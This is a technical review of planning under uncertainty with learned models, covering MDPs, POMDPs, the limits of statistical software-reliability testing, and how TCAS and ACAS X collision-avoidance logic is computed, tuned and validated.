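# Decision-making under uncertainty with learned models in aerospace and energy systems

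## Planning under uncertainty and the reliability that engineering demands

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose a sequence of actions without knowing exactly what state a system is in or how each action will affect it. Its mathematics comes mostly from operations research and control engineering, and artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted much of it. Aerospace and energy systems involve many such decisions. A pilot on a collision course has to climb or descend before knowing what the other aircraft will do. A grid operator commits power stations hours ahead without knowing how hard the wind will blow. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or leaves it running based on sensor readings that may be wrong.

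For decades engineers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Increasingly, they use algorithms to produce them, either by optimising against a probabilistic model of the system or by training a controller in simulation. ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision avoidance systems, bases its advice on a table of numbers that an optimiser computed. Much of the difficulty in certifying learned controllers arises because these planning methods aim for good average performance, while safety engineering is concerned with events so rare that most people who work on a system will never see one.

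### States, actions and rewards

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If earlier history matters, the designer must include it in the state.

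A policy gives an action for every state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, and the Bellman equation characterises it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer can solve it by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. If the problem has a natural end, such as the moment when two aircraft pass, the computer can work backwards from there.

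In an example with invented numbers, a feedwater pump at a power plant is sound, worn or failed, and each week the operator either runs it or services it. A week of running earns 1 unit, but a sound pump has a 5% chance of becoming worn and a worn pump has a 20% chance of failing. Servicing costs 2 units and a failure costs 20, and in both cases the pump is sound again a week later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the Bellman equation gives values of 85.9 for a sound pump, 83.0 for a worn one and 65.0 for a failed one. Running the worn pump for another week is worth 1 + 0.99 × (0.8 × 83.0 + 0.2 × 65.0) = 79.6. Servicing it is worth 83.0, so the best policy is to service the pump as soon as it is worn.

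The aircraft problem has the same structure but many more states. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues modelled an unmanned aircraft with the performance limits of the Global Hawk, a US Air Force surveillance drone. The transition function has to cover whatever the intruding aircraft might do next, and the cost function weighs collisions against departures from the flight plan. The number of states is the practical obstacle. Five state variables with 20 levels each produce 3.2 million states, so designers work hard to use few variables.

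### When the state is hidden

Nobody looks inside the pump every week, and no radar reports an intruder's exact position. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The decision-maker keeps a belief state b, a probability for each possible true state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

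b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state the system could now be in. The factor in front weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to one.

The radar that Temizer and colleagues simulated misses a real intruder 1% of the time and reports a non-existent one 1% of the time. Suppose the chance of an intruder is 1 in 1,000 before the radar reports anything. One detection raises that chance only to about 9%, because false reports from empty sky still outnumber true ones. A second detection raises it to about 91% if the radar's errors are independent, which they would not be if a bird stayed in its view.

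A POMDP policy maps beliefs to actions, so it can include actions taken only to gain information, which serve no purpose in an ordinary MDP because the state is already known. A plant operator, for example, might order a vibration test to learn whether a pump is worn. Temizer and colleagues found that their policies kept the collision risk low even when sensors covered only part of the sky, although the aircraft had to manoeuvre somewhat more. Large problems are intractable to solve exactly, so practical solvers sample a limited set of beliefs and approximate the rest. Most of the computation happens before flight, and applying the finished policy on board takes little computing power.

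### Three techniques under one name

People use "AI planning" for at least three techniques, and a learned component sits in a different place in each.

One is the offline solution just described, in which engineers write down a model, solve it on the ground and install the result. Learning enters mainly through the model, whose probabilities come from data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes models of how aircraft behave near each other, fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. A neural network can also compress the finished table to save memory. Even if the model is flawed, the policy is fixed and a reviewer can recompute it.

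Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. A program runs the current policy in a simulator, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. The policy is now usually a neural network, and sometimes the simulator is learned as well. RL needs only a simulator to sample from, so it doesn't require an explicit list of transition probabilities or a state divided into discrete cells. Katz and colleagues mention deep RL for collision avoidance only briefly, and warn that it is often brittle and needs careful tuning to produce safe logic.

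Model predictive control (MPC) computes each action as it is needed instead of storing a policy. At every step, the controller estimates the current state from new measurements, searches for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, subject to limits such as line ratings or temperatures, and carries out only the first action. Re-solving at every step corrects for small errors in the model, but the solver must always finish on time, and nobody can inspect all of the controller's decisions in advance. A learned component can supply the dynamics, the forecast of wind or demand, or an estimate of the value of the state at the end of the horizon. Some designers also train a network to imitate the solver, which produces a learned policy.

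### Randomness and ignorance

An MDP can represent aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves. The worn pump has a 20% chance of failing in a given week, and more records will not tell the operator which week it will fail. The operator may also be unsure whether 20% is the right figure. This is epistemic uncertainty, which better data can reduce. The Bellman equation has no term for it because the equation is written for known transition probabilities T.

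The distinction matters even in the toy example. If the true weekly failure probability of a worn pump were below about 1%, the best policy would change to running the pump until it breaks. Suppose the plant's records contain ten weeks of running with a worn pump and no failures. At 95% confidence, those records are compatible with any weekly failure probability from zero to about 26%, so the operator cannot tell from them which policy is right. A solver given a single probability will still return a single policy, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

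Katz and colleagues divide the uncertainty in collision avoidance into outcome uncertainty (what the aircraft will do next) and state uncertainty (where they are now). A POMDP handles both, but neither category covers doubt about the model itself. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, point to "robust" Markov models as a formal way to represent the ignorance that comes with modelling from data. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that much of the doubt about whether a system meets its failure rate is also epistemic, so expert judgement will still play a part in reliability claims.

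### The targets and their units

The best-known reliability target comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. This is the usual numerical interpretation of a requirement that no such failure should be expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even a system that just meets this target has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner carries many such systems. For comparison, Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at roughly one per 650 million flight hours.

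Industrial plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It rates a function that acts only when needed, like an emergency shutdown, by its probability of failing when called on. It rates a function that acts frequently or continuously by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failure probability per demand (rarely called on) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous) |
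|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

It is easier to assign software to one of these bands than to show that the software meets it. The standard recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that it also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

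Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. Common benchmarks are 10⁻⁴ for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new designs. For each accident sequence, analysts multiply how often the initial fault occurs by the probability that each layer of protection then fails, and they sum the results. If a plant needs an emergency trip once a year, and the trip system fails once in 10,000 demands and has no backup, that sequence alone can reach the 10⁻⁴ benchmark. Designers therefore either add a separate layer or require higher reliability from the existing one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that the proposed UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor needed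 10⁻⁹.

Power grids follow the N-1 criterion, a rule that uses no probabilities. It requires the system to survive the loss of any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator, without cascading overloads. A computer can check this by brute force. For a grid of 10,000 elements, that takes 10,000 simulations per operating state, while checking every pair of losses (N-2) would take about 50 million. But a controller that passes the check in every state its designers tested may still steer the grid into a state they didn't test, and the criterion gives no estimate of how often that happens.

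### Why testing cannot reach the targets

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for N hours without failing is e^(−λN). To bound λ with 95% confidence after a clean run, find the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at a little over 75 million flight hours a year, so the world fleet would need around 40 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. By the same arithmetic, even much less strict targets are impractical to demonstrate by testing. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at RAND that demonstrating a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile with 95% confidence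 would take a driverless car fleet 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop.

Two papers from 1993 based a general argument on this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system under test, and 114 years with 10,000. They then examined possible ways to avoid this much testing.

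One way to estimate software reliability is to fix bugs as testing reveals them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to published failure data for each of six programs. For the first program, the trend reached the required level after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

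Redundancy works well for hardware, but it is less dependable for software because separately written versions of a program can fail together. If three teams write the same program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails independently once in a million runs, the vote fails about 3 times in 10¹² runs. That figure depends on independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence allows. A test of feasible length also cannot show that a particular set of versions fails independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate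 the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. There is no obvious reason to expect several neural networks trained on the same data to do better.

Littlewood and Strigini made their case in Bayesian terms, where an assessor starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it. With a prior that represents near-total ignorance, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore 50%. Doing much better requires a confident prior. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially believe that figure before the test begins. A developer's good record provides only limited confidence of this kind. After n successes in n projects, and with no other information, the expected probability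 of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight.

Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed can complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months, and RL developers already run simulators in large numbers. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test rig is faithful and whether the program that marks each run as pass or fail is correct. Three billion hours without a failure in a simulator bound the failure rate only in that simulator. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in audits of what AI agents can do. A perfect audit record supports a claim about deployment only if the probabilities measured in the audit are at least as high as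 those in deployment, which the audit does not test.

### Replies that use prior evidence

Aircraft with software in their flight controls fly every day, and the software rarely causes them to crash. Either the industry has been lucky or it has some other kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe two camps of engineers. One rejects probabilities for design faults and wants better development practice. The other cites the infeasibility argument to defend certification as it stands, without a reliability figure for software. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both, because choosing between sets of practices already requires judging which one makes accidents rarer.

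The most developed alternative starts from the observation that careful development is evidence that software has no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give this a probability, P. Fault-free software never fails, so the chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least P. An assessor who is 90% sure of fault-freeness can be at least 90% sure of no failure over the life of the fleet, where testing alone would have needed the billions of hours. That leaves the other 10%, in which the software is faulty and might fail often, and here operating experience comes in. If the faulty version fails with probability q on each demand, the chance of surviving m more demands after k clean ones is

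[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(k+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^k]

The value of q is unknown, but the assessor can use the minimum of the expression over all possible values as a lower bound. The minimum lies between the two extremes, where the expression equals 1: if q is 0, the software never fails, and if q is 1, a single success proves it fault-free. For a fleet of constant size that has had one failure-free year, the chance of another is at least about 83% when P = 0.5 and about 97% when P = 0.9, whatever the value of q.

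Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why aircraft certification works. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, which is far too few to establish the safety of the 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights of a successful type, but may be enough for the first six months of a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong in those six months, they support the next six with more aircraft, and so on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method for rolling out a new system in stages while keeping the risk acceptable. An obvious objection is that the early fleet's passengers are exposed to risk in order to supply the evidence. The method limits how many are exposed at once, but it still needs a believable P to begin with.

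The argument's weak point is P, the probability that a system will never fail. Rushby and colleagues proposed to estimate it by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, or by counting systems that never had, but acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses. Confidence formed before a system enters service can also be badly misplaced, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. The idea of being "fault-free" may not even apply to learned components. A program that implements a decision table correctly can be free of faults relative to its specification, but a neural network that recognises runways or forecasts demand will have some error rate above zero, so the argument can no longer rely on a solid probability of never failing.

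Conservative Bayesian inference, of which this calculation is a special case, doesn't depend on that term. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only what the evidence supports, for instance 70% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 95% that it is below 10⁻³. Many priors fit those statements. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation after the observed record, and reports that probability. The worst prior always concentrates its probability on a few isolated points. Which prior is worst depends on the data and on the claim, so an assessor cannot pick a pessimistic-looking one in advance and assume that it is safe. For example, a prior under which the software should fail almost immediately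 becomes very optimistic after a few successes.

The worst case also depends on the statistical model behind it. Most of these calculations treat successive demands as independent, but a controller that meets similar traffic or weather all afternoon is in effect repeating one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption and shows that when the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence in a reliability bound can fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a mediocre system with strongly correlated outcomes would also produce a long streak.

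Coarse operational records can also mislead safety assessments. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In its example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log records four failures but not their types, the assessor lacks necessary information, and the natural fix of treating the coarse data pessimistically can still give dangerously optimistic conclusions. Collision alerts and grid alarms are subject to the same two kinds of error, which have very different consequences.

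Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to an operating context with fewer adverse situations, 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. The assessor starts 80% confident that the system meets its target, and 90% confident that it does no worse in the new context than in the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new context, the conservative confidence is 84.4% if the old record is ignored. Including a thousand clean scenarios from the old context raises it to about 89.9%, and more old data adds little beyond that because the two starting beliefs limit how high the confidence can go. Retraining a neural network poses a harder version of the same problem. The new weights have no operating record of their own, and somebody has to justify the belief that they are no worse than the old ones.

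## How aircraft collision avoidance computes its decisions

Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. It works automatically and independently of air traffic control, mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to determine their range, bearing and altitude. A traffic alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, known as the intruder. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The pilots carry out these instructions themselves. The intended successor to TCAS, ACAS Xa, is part of the ACAS X family and gives pilots the same kinds of advisory, but it uses a very different method to choose among them.

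### The rules in TCAS

TCAS extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines. It mainly uses the range to the intruder divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left if neither aircraft changes course (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*). A modified version of this calculation allows for an intruder that accelerates towards the aircraft. TCAS issues an advisory if the time left falls below a threshold and the projected vertical gap is also too small. The time threshold rises with altitude, from 15 to 35 seconds according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*.

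TCAS next chooses a direction. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical space when the aircraft pass. It then projects each advisory in that direction, using the same assumptions about the pilot, and picks the mildest one that leaves enough space. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. Limiting or stopping the climb would leave too little space, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute and keeps 2,500 feet per minute available as a stronger option. Many further rules cover poor radar tracks, changes of advisory and multiple intruders.

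Engineers judge collision avoidance systems by near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Counting NMACs instead of collisions lets a simulator treat aircraft as points. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125), and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow their advisories (roughly 0.016).

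### Nuisance alerts and the Überlingen collision

When an aircraft is climbing to level off 1,000 feet below another, projecting its path in a straight line makes it look as if the two will collide. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal, safe operations, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), which used over 100,000 encounters recorded around 21 busy US terminal areas. About half of the alerts come from aircraft that are visually maintaining 500 feet of vertical separation, which is normal practice in the United States. Another 15% come from airport traffic patterns and 12% from approaches to parallel runways.

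These nuisance alerts are also a safety problem. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that pilots approaching closely spaced parallel runways often inhibit resolution advisories because they receive so many. These pilots then have no advisories where aircraft fly unusually close together.

The assumption about pilots failed more seriously on 1 July 2002, when two TCAS-equipped aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both descended, the first because an air traffic controller had told them to. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that reversing the second aircraft's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules did not allow this.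 Engineers later added a rule for this situation, and standard procedure now gives a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction.

Adding rules like this one is slow. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. One correction had unexpected effects in other parts of the logic, and according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, by 2010 the system contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". They proposed that engineers instead agree on models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, and on how bad each outcome would be, and let a computer work out the advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun formal research on such a system in 2009.

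### Collision avoidance as a Markov decision process

The vertical version of ACAS X describes an encounter with five state variables: the altitude difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until they lose horizontal separation. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. Engineers usually write this MDP with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, which is mathematically equivalent.

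The variable τ replaces all the horizontal geometry. Describing the encounter directly would take at least three more variables: the distance to the intruder, the relative speed, and the direction of relative motion. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, used about 213,000 discrete states for the vertical situation and 730,000 for the horizontal one. Combining the two would give over 150 billion states. But vertical advisories do not steer the aircraft left or right, and if they do not affect horizontal motion at all, a computer can solve the two parts separately.

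For the horizontal part, it calculates D_k(u), the probability that an encounter with horizontal state u reaches horizontal conflict in exactly k seconds. For the vertical part, it calculates J_k(v, a), the expected cost of advisory a in vertical state v if conflict is k seconds away. In flight, the system combines them:

J(v, u, a) = Σₖ D_k(u) J_k(v, a)

with one further term for encounters that do not reach conflict within the planning horizon of 39 seconds. The two tables together take up about 500 megabytes, while a single table for the full problem would take over a terabyte.

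Because of this separation, the vertical logic cannot plan a turn. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has a second table for turns, which instead reduces the vertical motion to a single time. Stroeve points out that solving the vertical and horizontal problems separately does not give the best combined manoeuvre in three dimensions.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modeled the intruder as having a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, about a tenth of g. The intruder usually continues roughly as before but may start to climb or descend at any moment. They still modeled the pilot as responding exactly five seconds after a first advisory, an assumption later work relaxed.

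The designers express their priorities through penalties. In this early version, the penalty is 1 for an NMAC, 0.001 for a new alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing it, and there is a tiny reward for each second without an advisory. Ignoring the other terms, the system issues an alert if doing so reduces the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.001. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes an FAA contractor who gave 0.01 as an example of the alert penalty, which would raise that threshold to 0.01.

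### Working backwards from the end of the encounter

A small invented example shows how the computer finds the policy. Relative altitude moves in whole units. In each step without an advisory, it stays the same with probability 0.5 and moves one unit up or down with probability 0.25 each. In each step with an advisory, it moves one unit in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays the same. Each step under an advisory carries a penalty of 0.08, and ending at zero relative altitude carries a penalty of 1.

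Suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude with one step left. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.50, because half the time the altitude difference remains zero. An advisory is the better choice because its expected cost is 0.33, which is 0.08 for the advisory plus 0.25 for the remaining chance of collision. If the aircraft are one unit apart, an advisory to move away removes the risk at a cost of 0.08, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.25. If they are two units apart, they cannot collide in the time left, so waiting has no cost.

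The computer now uses the lowest cost in each state to solve the problem with two steps left. At zero altitude difference, waiting costs 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.205. An advisory costs 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.2225, so waiting is better this time.

| Altitude difference | Wait, one step left | Advise, one step left | Wait, two steps left | Advise, two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
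| 0 | 0.50 | **0.33** | **0.205** | 0.2225 |
| 1 unit | 0.25 | **0.08** | 0.1225 | **0.10** |
| 2 units | **0** | 0.08 | **0.02** | 0.08 |

The advisory costs in the table are for the better direction, and bold marks the lower cost. With two steps left, the best policy gives an advisory to an aircraft one unit away from the intruder's altitude but not to one at exactly the same altitude. At the same altitude, random movement has a good chance of separating the aircraft, and an advisory is still available if it does not. A simpler system that issued alerts whenever the probability of collision without an advisory exceeded 30% would do the opposite, because that probability is 37.5% at the same altitude and 25% one unit away. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos criticise threshold methods for not accounting for what happens if the system delays an alert.

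The same pattern appears in the simplified ACAS X policies that Katz and colleagues plot. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the policies issue an alert later, once it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. They also issue no advisory when a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to prevent.

The real calculation repeats these steps for many more states, up to 10 million according to Kochenderfer and colleagues in 2012. The optimisation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. There are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, but working backwards accounts for all of them without listing any. The resulting table gives the expected cost of every advisory in every state. It took up about 300 megabytes in the 2012 version, and Stroeve puts the tables for the current ACAS Xa at 80 megabytes.

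Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared their optimised logic with TCAS in a million simulated encounters. Their logic had 2 near mid-air collisions, compared with 101 for TCAS. It issued alerts in 54% of encounters instead of 99%, and reversed an advisory 1,242 times instead of 193,582. However, the test gave the new logic an advantage because the simulated aircraft moved according to the same random model that the optimiser had used. They called for tests with more realistic encounter models, such as radar-based ones.

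### Choosing an advisory from an uncertain position

The table gives costs for known states, but an aircraft's sensors never supply one exactly. TCAS works with a single best estimate of where the intruder is. ACAS X represents its belief state as a set of possible states with weights, which it updates every second. For each advisory, it averages the costs in the table using these weights, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and selects the advisory with the lowest average:

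a* = argminₐ Σₛ b(s) J(s, a)

This method, called QMDP, solves the problem in advance as if the state were always known, and accounts for uncertainty about the state only when choosing an action.

In the toy example, suppose one step is left and the intruder is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below. Waiting costs 0.25 either way. An advisory to climb costs 0.08 if the intruder is below and 0.83 if it is above, for an average of 0.455, so QMDP gives no advisory. A system that used only the average position would place the intruder at the same altitude as the aircraft, where an advisory has a lower cost in the table than waiting. It would therefore issue an advisory, at an average cost of 0.455, when waiting would cost 0.25.

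A known weakness of QMDP is that it never takes an action just to gain information. Each cost in the table assumes perfect knowledge from the next step on, so averaging those costs assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step. Suppose that two steps are left in the split case above, that no new measurement will arrive unless requested, and that a radar query with a cost of 0.02 would reveal the altitude difference at the next step. Before adding the cost of the query, QMDP estimates the cost of waiting as 0.1225 with or without it, so it skips the query. The true cost of waiting without the query is 0.25, because the right direction to maneuver would still be unknown. With the query, the total is only 0.1425.

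This probably matters less for airliners, because their measurements arrive every second whatever advisory is in force. It could matter more for an unmanned aircraft with a camera, which can lose sight of an intruder when the unmanned aircraft manoeuvres. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues computed policies that do plan for future observations. One of their simulated sensors could see only 15 degrees above or below the horizontal. Their solver produces a graph in which each node is a manoeuvre and each sensor reading leads to another node. It simulates many encounters to decide which nodes to add and needs no grid of states.

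The new policies reduced collision risk by up to a factor of 70 compared with earlier POMDP policies. But they could also turn, while the earlier policies could only climb or descend, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from planning for observations.

### Online costs, coordination and several intruders

Some requirements are hard to include in the table. For example, an advisory to descend is dangerous close to the ground, but height above ground is not a state variable. ACAS X therefore adds costs to the table's values during flight. These online costs discourage descents at low altitude and can adapt the advice to a particular type of aircraft. Because of them, the final advice is not exactly the solution of the original MDP. The optimiser calculated the cost of waiting as if every advisory would still be available a few seconds later, which may not be true near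 the ground.

Online costs also help to coordinate two aircraft. If both have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address is the leader and chooses its advisory first. It then sends the follower a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the follower's system adds a large cost to every advisory that would violate this instruction. A joint decision could be better in theory, but it would require more communication and computing. The leader-follower scheme also works between ACAS X and TCAS, which will both be in use for many years.

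Turns are harder to coordinate than vertical maneuvers, in which one aircraft should go up and the other down. Aircraft meeting head-on should both turn in the same direction, such as to their own right, but when one aircraft is overtaking another, the two should turn in opposite directions. When paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious. To coordinate turns, ACAS Xu solves a second MDP whose actions are the messages the leader can send, and stores the result in a separate coordination table.

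For encounters with several intruders, TCAS uses another set of hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately, takes the highest cost of each advisory across the intruders, and selects the advisory for which this worst cost is lowest. If one intruder is on the left and another is equally close on the right, turning either way may be equally bad, and the system may advise no turn. This method avoids solving a much larger problem for every possible group of aircraft. However, an advisory that is moderately risky with respect to two intruders scores the same as one that is moderately risky with respect to only one.

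### Fifteen months of tuning

A solver finds the best policy for a given set of costs, but nobody knew in advance which costs would produce advice that pilots and controllers would accept. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months. In each round, the team set the costs, computed a new table, simulated it on millions of encounters and on recorded TCAS alerts, and compared the results with TCAS. The new system had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, including the risk ratio, the number of alerts and reversals, and how often the system instructed a pilot to cross the intruder's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to do.

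The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of those alerts told pilots to climb or descend, which disrupts traffic. In response, the team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many climb and descend alerts with milder advice to level off or limit vertical speed. The final version issued less than half as many reversals and altitude crossings as TCAS, about half as many alerts overall, and 28% fewer disruptive alerts.

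ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Holland and colleagues also separated the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that a system fails to prevent from those it causes by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The NMACs caused by the system accounted for 1.62 percentage points of the risk ratio for TCAS and 0.81 points for ACAS X. ACAS X therefore caused half as many NMACs as TCAS, but these made up more than half of the NMACs that remained with ACAS X.

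Groups with different interests had to agree on how the costs would balance safety against disruption. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, the European air traffic management programme, manufacturers and pilot associations among these groups. They also describe methods for inferring a group's preferences from a series of choices, and statistical approximations that predict the effect of a new cost without repeating every simulation.

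Problems that the cost function leaves out can still occur. ACAS Xu gives remote pilots guidance on keeping well clear of other traffic, as well as advice for avoiding collisions. Stroeve simulated two unmanned aircraft flying at equal speeds on paths that crossed at 45 degrees, with one remote pilot following the well-clear guidance strictly. That pilot's aircraft turned away, turned back towards its route when the guidance allowed it, and had to turn away again, never getting past the other aircraft. This happened partly because the simulated pilot steered back to the planned course as soon as possible, but a system that only estimates the risk of coming too close also has no way to favour a route that gets the aircraft to its destination.

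Tuning can also fit a system too closely to the simulations. Earlier validation studies simulated encounters without altimeter errors, then added the errors to the miss distance. Stroeve included the errors during the encounters, where they can change the advisories. In encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated probability of an NMAC by 5.6% for TCAS and by 63% for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa to the simpler simulations. The percentages probably exaggerate the difference, since ACAS Xa started with a considerably lower risk in these encounters. However, its increases were also larger in the other sets of encounters where the risk was not close to zero.

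Outsiders cannot easily check the tuning. The published standard for ACAS Xa contains 362 algorithms over 489 pages, and the standards body RTCA distributes the tables separately, but Stroeve notes that the standard omits the MDP and its costs. A reviewer can therefore look up the system's advice for any state but cannot recompute the tables from the standard alone.

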